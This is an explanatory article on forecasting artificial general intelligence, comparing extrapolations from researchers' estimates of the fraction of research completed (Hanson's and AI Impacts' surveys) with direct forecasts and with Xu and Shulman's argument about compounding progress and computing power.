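# Forecasting AGI with and without an estimate of how much of the research is done

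## What does it mean to say that part of the research toward AGI is done?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Most accounts date the field of artificial intelligence (AI) to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, and building such software has been one of the field's central aims ever since. Forecasters call a prediction of AGI's arrival a timeline. The most useful timelines give a probability for each date, because a single date doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks an earlier arrival is. In a large 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

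One way to forecast AGI is to estimate what share of the necessary research is done and extrapolate how long the rest will take. If a field has done a tenth of the research in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the remaining nine tenths will take another 180 years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, began asking AI researchers in 2012 how much of the research was done. Other forecasters don't use such an estimate, arguing that nobody knows how much research AGI requires in total.

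### Where the finish line is

Saying that part of the research toward AGI is done assumes an end point, and definitions of AGI differ on where it is. OpenAI's charter sets it at systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at an AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, leaving out physical abilities and specialized professional know-how. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, requires software that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task and costs no more than the human would.

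Such choices can move a forecast by decades. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND explain part of this 69-year gap by the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also treat the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of a question changes the answer. The median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

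Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

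Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions that require a full profile of human abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills, did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so another scorer might judge some of them differently.

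### The fraction completed

In 2016 the research group behind AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned the idea of a share into a survey question (HLAI stands for human-level AI). It asked machine-learning researchers to consider three points in the area they worked in:

- A: where the area stood when the respondent started working in it
- B: where it stands now
- C: where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks

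The fraction completed, f, is the distance covered so far divided by the whole distance:

f = (B − A) / (C − A)

Suppose a field's ability can be measured on a scale where human level is 100. The field was at 20 when a researcher joined and is at 28 today. It has gained 8 of the 80 points it needed when the researcher joined, so f is 10%. Counting from zero would give 28%, but that includes progress made before then. A researcher who joined thirty years ago and one who joined five years ago have different values of A, so their fractions mean little without the number of years each one covers.

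In this question, C is human level in one subfield, such as speech recognition or robotics. AI Impacts extended this to AGI by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AGI might arrive earlier than this assumption implies if a few fast subfields are enough, or later if it depends on a subfield that does not exist yet.

The extrapolation itself is short. If a fraction f took t years, and the average pace stays the same, the whole distance takes t/f years. Subtracting the years already worked leaves

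years remaining = t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

For the two ends of the range that Hanson first guessed for his own part of AI, this gives:

- 5% in 20 years: 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years left
- 10% in 20 years: 20 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 180 years left

The forecast is more sensitive to the estimate of how much is done when that estimate is small. Raising it from 5% to 6% shortens the forecast by 67 years, while raising it from 50% to 51% shortens it by less than one. The forecast also depends on the definition of AGI. If a forecaster keeps A and B where they are but adopts a definition that puts C twice as far from A, the estimate falls from 10% to 5% and the forecast grows by 200 years, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the field.

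### Problems, abilities and effort

"We are 10% of the way" can mean that 10% of the research problems have been solved, that AI has 10% of human abilities, or that 10% of the required effort has been made. There is no reason to expect these three percentages to be the same.

The share of the research that is done can mean the share of research problems solved. If AGI needs ten breakthroughs and researchers have made four, the research is 40% done in this sense. Calculating this share requires a complete list of the problems, weighted by difficulty, since the last one could be harder than all the others together. Davidson treats the problems that researchers must still solve and how today's best systems compare with AGI in ability as separate lines of inquiry.

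The share of human abilities that AI has matched is a test result, and the clearest example is the "AGI score" of Hendrycks and colleagues, which runs from 0% to 100%. It covers ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth ten points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of data on ability tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning and retain new information. GPT-5's score doesn't mean that 57% of the research was done in 2025, because Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and the weights don't reflect how hard each ability is to build. The ten points missing for memory storage might require one good idea or decades of work, and the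 score would be 57% in either case.

The share of the required effort already spent can be measured in years of researchers' time, money, or computation. The effort spent so far is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knows how much AGI will take in total. Effort also doesn't accumulate evenly over time. Davidson cites a finding that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11% a year over two decades. If a field's workforce had always grown at that rate, almost nine tenths of its work to date would have been done in the latest twenty years. The extrapolation formula divides calendar years by a share of progress, so it doesn't directly account for effort. It holds only if each year brings the same amount of progress, whatever the size of the field.

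### Four terms from forecasting

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. When asked privately how much longer a finished draft would take, everyone answered about two years. This was an **inside view**, a forecast based on the specific steps of the project, in this case the chapters still to write and the time the first ones had taken.

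One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development, and Kahneman asked him how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. A forecast from the record of similar projects is an **outside view**, and the set of similar projects is its reference class. The team finished its book eight years later. The members had thought they were a third of the way through (one year of three) when they were only a ninth (one year of nine). Kahneman gives several reasons for the error, including that the early chapters were easier than the rest and that nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic delays to come. He calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke rather than proof of the method.

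A **prior** is the probability a person holds before taking particular evidence into account. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. If all we know is that she lives in New York City, our guess should start from the average for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team, our guess should be higher. The outside view and the inside view can work together in this way, with the reference class supplying the starting point and the details of the case supplying the correction.

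A **hazard rate** is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For example, in the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2022, a man of 30 has a 0.23% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 80 has a 6.1% chance. The 6.1% applies only to men who have reached 80. Fewer than half of newborn boys reach that age at these rates, so a newborn boy's chance of dying at 80 is lower, about 2.9%. Hazard rates also apply to machine parts and any other waiting time. IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines the rate at a given moment as the probability density of failure at that moment divided by the probability of having survived until then.

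The hazard rate for AGI is the chance that it arrives next year if it has not arrived before. Hanson gave an example in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If AGI will come in one unpredictable leap and the average wait is 200 years, the chance is 1 in 200 every year. If progress instead comes in many small steps and the field is only halfway, the chance of AGI in the next five years is much smaller than that rate would imply. An estimate of the fraction completed therefore changes the expected date and also shifts probability from the near future to the years when the remaining steps should be finished.

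People debating AGI apply the labels "inside view" and "outside view" differently, which causes some confusion. Hanson called his extrapolation from the fraction completed an outside view. Davidson classifies much the same exercise, comparing current systems with AGI and projecting the current rate of progress, as an inside view. Kahneman's story supports Davidson's labeling, since the textbook team was also extrapolating from its own finished work. Hanson's label is still partly justified, because a researcher who looks back over twenty years in a field is at least consulting a record, while one who names a date for AGI may be relying on little more than a hunch.

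### Whether anyone can judge the fraction

Hanson thinks the best people to ask how far there is to go are those who have worked in an area for a long time. A newcomer sees AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and thinks everything else must be close, while a veteran can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go tractable. Hanson also argues that people asked about AI in general at some distant date answer from a simple theory that leaves out the messy details, whereas people asked about the past twenty years in their own field think of all the obstacles that remain. He doesn't claim that the answers are precise, and in 2019 he concluded only that "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there."

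The two kinds of question produce different answers. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Katja Grace (2015) noticed that researchers put human-level AI thirty or forty years away when asked for a date, yet most of those who talked to Hanson thought their subfields had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years, with little acceleration. At a steady pace, those answers are centuries apart. Among the possible explanations Grace listed were that people are overoptimistic about dates, which would support Hanson, and that the share of the distance covered is so hard to estimate that answers about it are meaningless.

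Davidson starts without such estimates, though he doesn't go as far as calling them meaningless. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, which Hanson reviewed, he gives "what percentage of the way are we to developing AGI?" as an example of a difficult question that relies heavily on judgment. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI does not exist yet. The probability that person should give to AGI by a certain year is a prior, which evidence about the state of the field can then raise or lower. Davidson says one strength of his approach is that it avoids claims like "we're X% of the way", for readers who doubt that anyone can make such judgments reliably. He also lists as a weakness that it ignores all evidence about how close AGI is, which some people consider the most important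 evidence.

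## What timelines follow from researchers' own estimates of the fraction?

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a conference on probabilistic AI. From the other talks, he estimated that probability-related AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in about twenty years, the figure used in the arithmetic above. He had noticed no acceleration, and thought progress might even have slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with him. Hanson reasoned that if this figure was typical of AI as a whole, human-level ability was at least a century away at the current pace, and maybe many centuries.

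### Hanson's survey

To find out whether the figure was typical, Hanson put the same question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and talks between 2012 and 2017, limiting the survey to those with at least twenty years in their subfield. He asked how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities, and whether the pace had changed. About 15 people answered, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. The last column below applies the extrapolation formula to each answer, counting from the year it was given.

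| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
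| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
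| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

The most common answer is 5%, but the forecasts range from zero to about four thousand years. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between subfields, but researchers in the same or neighboring subfields also disagreed. Cardie thought language processing had covered 20% of the distance by 2013. Three years later, after what he saw as a burst of progress, Kautz said 10%. Faltings and Kautz both thought that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions (such as drawing up a timetable), had passed human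 level decades earlier, but Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10% and thought it was slowing down. The researchers almost certainly didn't all mean the same thing by "human level".

After the first few answers, Hanson clarified that he wanted people to judge their field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. He pointed out that one can always look back and define areas in which AI has made great progress, and that a survey of those areas would be biased toward success. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told him that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. So someone who defines the subfield as speech recognition will report a larger fraction than someone who defines it as everything that language researchers were attempting in 1994.

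Hanson's rule removes that bias but may introduce others. Researchers tend to leave problems once they are solved, so people who have spent twenty years on one problem are more likely to be working on a stubborn one. The rule also excludes anyone whose subfield is younger than twenty years, and young subfields may be progressing faster. Hanson had also published his own guess before he asked most of the others, and people answering face to face may have moved their answers toward it. The survey had only about 15 respondents, all people he happened to meet, so it is better evidence that some experienced researchers thought AI was far from human level than of how far away it was.

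### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators put the question to a more systematic sample in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), crediting the approach to Hanson. They surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and gave each person a random subset of the questions. Respondents who got this question began by naming the area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated the fraction completed since they joined, using the points A, B and C described earlier. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

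This differs from Hanson's version in two ways that matter for the results. The period was as long as each respondent's career, so a researcher three years out of a doctorate could answer. The question also didn't ask people to use an old definition of their area. Many respondents named "deep learning" or "deep neural networks", which had become popular because of recent successes. Hanson was trying to avoid this kind of selection.

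AI Impacts received 111 answers and used 107. It dropped those that put a subfield at 100% or more because it wanted to know about subfields that had not yet reached human level. Dropping them makes the median forecast slightly later. Of the respondents, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people who answered the question about pace reported acceleration.

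### AI Impacts' extrapolations

In 2020 AI Impacts converted both sets of answers into forecasts. It applied the extrapolation formula to each respondent's answer and subtracted the years between that answer and 2020. For example, if a researcher said in 2016 that five years had covered 10% of the distance, the whole distance would take 50 years at that rate, leaving 45 years from 2016, or 41 from 2020. AI Impacts then took the median across respondents.

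| Respondents | Number | Median years left, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from Mitchell's answer of 5% in twenty years. At that rate, the remaining 95% would take 380 years from 2012, and eight of those had passed by 2020. The 2016 median comes from a very wide range of answers, four of which extrapolate to more than a thousand years.

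Treating these numbers as AGI forecasts requires two assumptions. The first is that each subfield will keep to the average pace its researchers have seen so far. Most respondents in 2016 thought the pace was rising, and if it keeps rising, the extrapolated dates are too late. If the recent pace came from a temporary boost, such as growth in computing power that later slows, the dates could be too early.

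The second assumption is that AGI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI instead required every subfield in Hanson's table to reach human level, the forecast would be about four thousand years. The fastest subfield, constraint satisfaction, had reached human level before the survey began, so that alone isn't sufficient for AGI. AI Impacts also took its median over respondents rather than subfields, which gives more weight to subfields with more respondents. The 107 researchers were concentrated in machine learning, and nobody in the 2016 sample worked on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

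AI Impacts guessed that progress in machine learning as a whole might be a better proxy for AGI than progress in a narrow subfield, so it compared the two. The median estimate was 32 years from 2020 among respondents who had named a broad area, and 44 among those who had named a narrow one, such as robotics. This is odd because machine learning as a whole could hardly reach human level before its parts did. The comparison may contain an error, because AI Impacts' counts for the two groups add up to 139, more than the number of answers it used. If the difference is real, people may judge a broad area more generously than a specific one.

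### Why experienced researchers' answers give later dates

In a February 2020 email, Hanson pointed out that his own survey had included only people with twenty years' experience in a field, and asked AI Impacts to limit its sample in the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142.

One explanation AI Impacts offers is that most of the progress happened recently. Suppose a field starts at 0 on a scale where human level is 100, climbs to 10 in fifteen years, and then climbs to 25 in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years has seen the field cover 25% of the distance and forecasts another 60 years. A newcomer who joined five years ago has seen it gain 15 of the 90 points that remained and forecasts another 25 years. Both have described the past correctly, and the veteran's forecast is longer only because its average includes the slow years.

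The other explanation is that newcomers overestimate the significance of recent progress. This fits Hanson's view that people learn from experience to notice the simplifying assumptions behind an impressive result.

A third possibility is that people say something like 10 or 15% whatever period they are asked about. The newcomers' median corresponds to an answer of about 15% from a researcher with five years in an area, and the veterans' median to about 12% from one with twenty years. If both were describing the same field, the veteran's percentage should be higher, as in the example above, because the veteran's twenty years include the newcomer's five. Recent acceleration alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern well. The two groups may also work in different areas, and a median of eight people could easily be off by decades.

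Which number to use depends on which of these explanations is right. AI Impacts suggests that AGI may come sooner than any of the extrapolated dates if progress keeps accelerating until human level. If the recent burst is unrepresentative, it suggests, the veterans' longer average is the better guide. Even the 2016 veterans' median time was less than half that of Hanson's sample. The remaining gap could come from the subfields he covered, his insistence on old definitions, or chance.

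### Hanson's case against direct forecasts

By his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson knew that most AI researchers, when asked directly, put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away. He thought this was inconsistent with their estimates of the fraction, and that one had to decide which answer to believe. He argued for believing the fraction because people asked about AI in general overlook obstacles they know well from their own field. His argument draws on construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think differently about distant, abstract things and close, specific ones. For example, he said, people are confident that they will have a happy marriage one day but much less sure whether their current relationship will go well next week.

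He also argued that direct forecasts change with the wording. He recalled that when researchers were asked when most people would lose their jobs, they gave a date about twice as far away as when they were asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything. The 2016 survey supports his argument. It asked directly about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than AGI. When respondents were asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away. When others were asked for its probability in 40 years, the median was 30%. When the survey first asked about a series of occupations and then asked when machines could do all of them, the median was 90 years. Respondents put the automation of AI research at 50 years, ten years later than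 the 40-year estimate for machines doing every task.

Later surveys found similar effects. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and found that asking for a year at a fixed probability produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for a probability at a fixed year (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that in the 2023 survey, the two wordings produced timelines of 17 and 34 years, respectively.

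All this is a good reason to distrust the direct forecasts, but it doesn't show that the fraction is more reliable. The 2016 questionnaire asked for the fraction in only one wording, so we can't tell whether a different wording would have changed those answers too. Estimating the fraction also requires researchers to judge something abstract and distant. They have watched the progress from A to B, but to work out a percentage they also need to know C, which they have never seen.

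The 2016 results also weaken Hanson's claim that the two methods disagree. The direct median was 40 years from 2016 and the extrapolated median was 36 years from 2020, so both give 2056. The match is partly luck, because other wordings of the direct question gave later dates and the extrapolated figure depends heavily on who is in the sample. Still, it shows that asking about the fraction doesn't by itself produce forecasts of centuries. Hanson got centuries by asking people with long careers, often in subfields outside machine learning. A proper test of his argument would compare those same people's direct forecasts with their estimates of the fraction.

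### Later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the fraction question word for word in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), under the heading "HLMI Outside view", but left it out of its summary of the results. It asked the question again in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants overall. The result appeared in October 2025, in the journal version of the survey paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The median extrapolation put human-level performance in the respondent's own area 19 years away, or about 2042. Direct forecasts from the same survey were 24 years for machines that outperform humans at every task and 93 years for the full automation of labor.

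Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the extrapolated date moved from 2056 to 2042. If the pace had stayed constant and respondents had judged it the same way, the wait would have shrunk from 40 years to 33. Instead it fell to 19. Part of the change could come from the sample, since the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences had similar opinions to the rest. Respondents' reports of acceleration offer a more direct explanation. In 2022, 56% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area, and 60% said so in 2023, but the extrapolation doesn't take these answers into account.

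The median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years. To forecast another 19 years by extrapolating from those five, they would have had to put the fraction at about 21%. Hanson would presumably object that most respondents had not worked in the area long enough to judge. A further round took place in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

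### The old estimates in 2026

Hanson's oldest answers are now 14 years old, enough time to compare them with what happened. Assuming a constant pace, we can derive a specific prediction for each subfield. Cardie's estimate of 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, which would have put language processing at 33% of the way by 2026. Kautz's estimate of 10% would have put it at 15%.

Both figures look much too low. Language models translate, summarize and answer open-ended questions, including the deeper kind that Norvig in 2014 thought machines were still far from answering. They can also write working software from instructions in plain English. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Language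 processing may not have fully reached human level, but it is hard to argue that two thirds of the distance remains.

Husfeldt estimated that research on human-understandable explanation had covered under 0.5% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, the total would still be under 1% in 2026. Whether that is accurate depends on where one puts C. If the goal is to produce explanations that people can follow, the estimate is far too low, because explaining things is among the most common uses of a chatbot. If the goal is for AI systems to give the true reasons for their own decisions, the estimate may be roughly fair. In the 2023 survey, only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users would be able to know those reasons by 2028.

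Robotic grasping is harder to assess. Dollar's answer of under 1% implies nearly two thousand more years, and would put the subfield below 2% in 2026. Researchers in 2023 expected much faster progress. They gave at least even odds that within ten years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee, though they put wiring a new house 17 years away. These are only forecasts, and Dollar may still have been right that robots' hands had barely begun to approach human ones in 2014. He also reported that progress was accelerating, which the extrapolation doesn't account for.

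Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction had passed human level by the 1990s, and three decades of superhuman performance in that field did not lead to AGI.

The language estimates may have failed because Cardie and Kautz were right about the past but the field then sped up, or because they overestimated how much remained. The outcome in 2026 fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether experienced researchers judge fractions badly. It does show that extrapolating their fractions at a constant pace gave poor forecasts in the subfield where AI has changed most. Direct forecasts have also had trouble. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and by mid-2026 80,000 Hours was listing a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's developments. It also listed AI's continuing difficulty running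 a business and several reasons why long timelines remain possible.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson said his method of using past experience as a guide works only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar. He thought then that they had. He saw AlphaGo as a jump of the size that computer science had produced occasionally for seventy years, and thought the excitement around it resembled that of earlier AI booms. He still put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. The interview took place three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. He wanted more work on finding single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, since such examples could change his view of intelligence, and on tracking how many American jobs machines had taken over.

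## Does progress add up evenly over the years?

The extrapolation formula assumes that if the first 10% of the distance took twenty years, each later 10% will take twenty years too. Mark Xu published an objection to this assumption in July 2021, based on interviews with the AI researcher Carl Shulman. They argue that a fraction means little until we know its unit, and that a natural unit can be a terrible one for extrapolation.

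The paper's example is a one-dollar investment growing at 10% a year. It reaches $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion about 24 years later. An investor who wants $10 billion could say, on reaching the first billion, that they are 10% of the way there, which is correct in dollars. But if they extrapolate from the time taken so far, they will expect to need about 2,170 years in total, about nine times the actual figure.

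The investor could instead count the ten factors of ten between $1 and $10 billion, each of which takes about 24 years. On this scale, the investor is 10% of the way there with $10 in the account, and multiplying 24 years by ten gives the right answer. This scale is called logarithmic because equal steps stand for equal multiplications, rather than equal additions as on a linear scale. Extrapolating at a constant pace works only on a scale where the thing being measured advances by the same amount each year.

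A researcher's "5% of the way" has no agreed unit, unlike money, which is measured in dollars. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like the one for temperature, where each extra degree means the same increase. We can often tell that one system is better than another, but not how much better. If that is right, neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale is correct by default, and the forecaster has to argue for the choice.

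### What twenty steady years can hide

Most of the researchers who told Hanson about the pace of progress reported no acceleration. If progress compounded, more of them would probably have noticed it speeding up.

Not necessarily. Suppose a subfield's ability grows by a fixed percentage each year, and that it gained 5% of the distance to human level over the last twenty years. The time left depends heavily on how fast the ability doubles:

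| Time for ability to double | Progress in the second decade, compared with the first | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| No compounding (constant pace) | The same | 380 |
| 20 years | 1.4 times as much | 68 |
| 10 years | 2 times as much | 39 |
| 5 years | 4 times as much | 21 |

A researcher would probably notice a fourfold speedup, but few people could reliably tell a decade of steady progress from one with 1.4 times as much, especially without an agreed way to measure progress. Yet that difference cuts the forecast from 380 years to 68. Econlib (2011) made a similar point in reply to Hanson's claim that automation advances slowly and steadily. It said that a long S-shaped curve looks straight for quite a while near the bottom.

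The table doesn't show that AI progress compounds. It shows that twenty years of roughly steady progress can't tell us whether it does.

### The computing power that a 372-year forecast implies

Xu and Shulman's main argument is a reductio: they accept the long forecast and work out what else it would commit us to. The computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's respondents were looking back on. A forecast that treats those years as typical therefore assumes that similar growth continues until AGI arrives. For the median of 372 years from Hanson's survey, the calculation goes like this:

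1. The world economy has grown by about 3.5% a year. If spending on the largest training run grows at the same rate for 372 years, it rises by a factor of about 10^5.
2. The price of computing has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. After 372 years, each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much.
3. Together, these multiply the computing power of the largest training run by about 10^53.
4. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. The largest run in the 2390s would therefore use about 10^76 FLOP.

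These assumptions are cautious, because AI developers had been devoting a growing share of the economy to computing, and the calculation leaves that out.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP of computation. The research group Epoch AI explains that this "evolution anchor" counts the computation performed since the first neurons appeared. The extrapolated training run is 10^35 times larger. It is also far more than conventional computers could have done with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, even at the physical limit of efficiency. Xu and Shulman reject the forecast because evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation and without a designer.

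The median of 142 years from the veterans in the 2016 survey leads to about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times the evolution estimate. Xu and Shulman consider this figure more arguable but still extremely high, since engineers working toward a goal ought to be much more efficient than natural selection.

The arithmetic alone doesn't show that AGI will come sooner. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that 10^76 FLOP is beyond physical limits, so growth in computing has to slow down long before the 2390s. AGI may need far less computing than the extrapolation implies, or progress may slow along with growth in computing, so that AGI takes even longer than 372 years. They choose the first possibility because of their comparison with evolution.

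The Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky that evolution produced intelligence, in which case 10^41 FLOP would usually not be enough. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Xu and Shulman doubt that luck hides much extra difficulty. They cite the timing of the major steps in evolution and the independent evolution of similar abilities in different lineages.

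### Why the last part might seem the largest

Xu and Shulman conclude that later growth in computing power must bring much more visible progress than earlier growth did, if computing power can't grow by another fifty-odd factors of ten and researchers are right that they have so far seen only 5 or 10% of the progress. They think people's estimates of the fraction completed will stay low for a long time and then rise quickly over the last few factors of ten in computing power.

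They support it with a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, yet most people would put an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities well below 90% of the way to human level. When chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time evolution took to reach human intelligence had passed, and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had happened. Someone estimating evolution's progress toward human intelligence would have given a low figure until almost the end.

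Hanson interprets the comparison differently. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he argues that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that the difference at first sped up innovation without directly improving performance. On this view, much of the distance between us and chimpanzees comes from thousands of years of accumulated inventions, and the final growth in brain size explains less of it than it seems to. This weakens the analogy with AI, though perhaps less for systems that train on humanity's writing and so start with much of what our ancestors had to discover.

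Boaz Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) shows how abrupt the change could be. It starts from the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI completes half the time, which has grown exponentially. Barak then assumes that the share of an occupation's tasks longer than a given length is inversely proportional to that length, so each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks still out of reach. AI can do almost nothing in the occupation until its horizon reaches the shortest tasks. After that, if the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from doing half of the tasks to 97% in two years.

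Barak calls the assumption about task lengths very rough and notes that the calculation ignores how long businesses take to adopt a technology. Automation as fast as the calculation predicts would also be a break with the past. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated have been automated each year. At that rate, going from half to 97% would take about 137 years. They used an AI research tool to make this measurement and describe it as "heroic", but even a large error wouldn't bring 137 years close to two.

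### Hanson's case for steady progress

In *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson explains why exponential growth in computing power might still have steady effects. Computing power that grows exponentially takes the same time to grow by each factor of ten. If the computing power needed to replace humans in different kinds of jobs is spread over many factors of ten, machines will take over jobs at a roughly steady pace.

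Hanson's spread is lognormal, so the requirements form a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the pace is steady only around the middle of the curve. Suppose computers could do 1% of jobs twenty years ago and can do 6% now. At a constant pace, they will reach half of all jobs in another 176 years. If the jobs follow Hanson's bell curve and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, they will reach half in about 40 years, because many more jobs lie near the middle of the curve. His own model is therefore a reason not to extrapolate at a constant pace from a small fraction.

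The jobs may also be more tightly bunched than a bell curve suggests. Seeing and moving take up a large part of the human brain. If most jobs depend on those abilities, their requirements may be close together, and machines could take over many of them within about a decade. A commenter on *Lognormal Jobs* replies that real jobs vary widely in what they demand, and that there is no clear reason for many of them to be just at the edge of human ability.

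Steady progress can also depend on exponential growth in effort. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines a world where everyone is an inventor, the population doubles every century, and each technological step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. Progress there is steady, at one step per century. If the population stopped growing, the next step would take two centuries and the one after that four. The inhabitants could therefore see steady progress and still be wrong to expect the same pace in the future.

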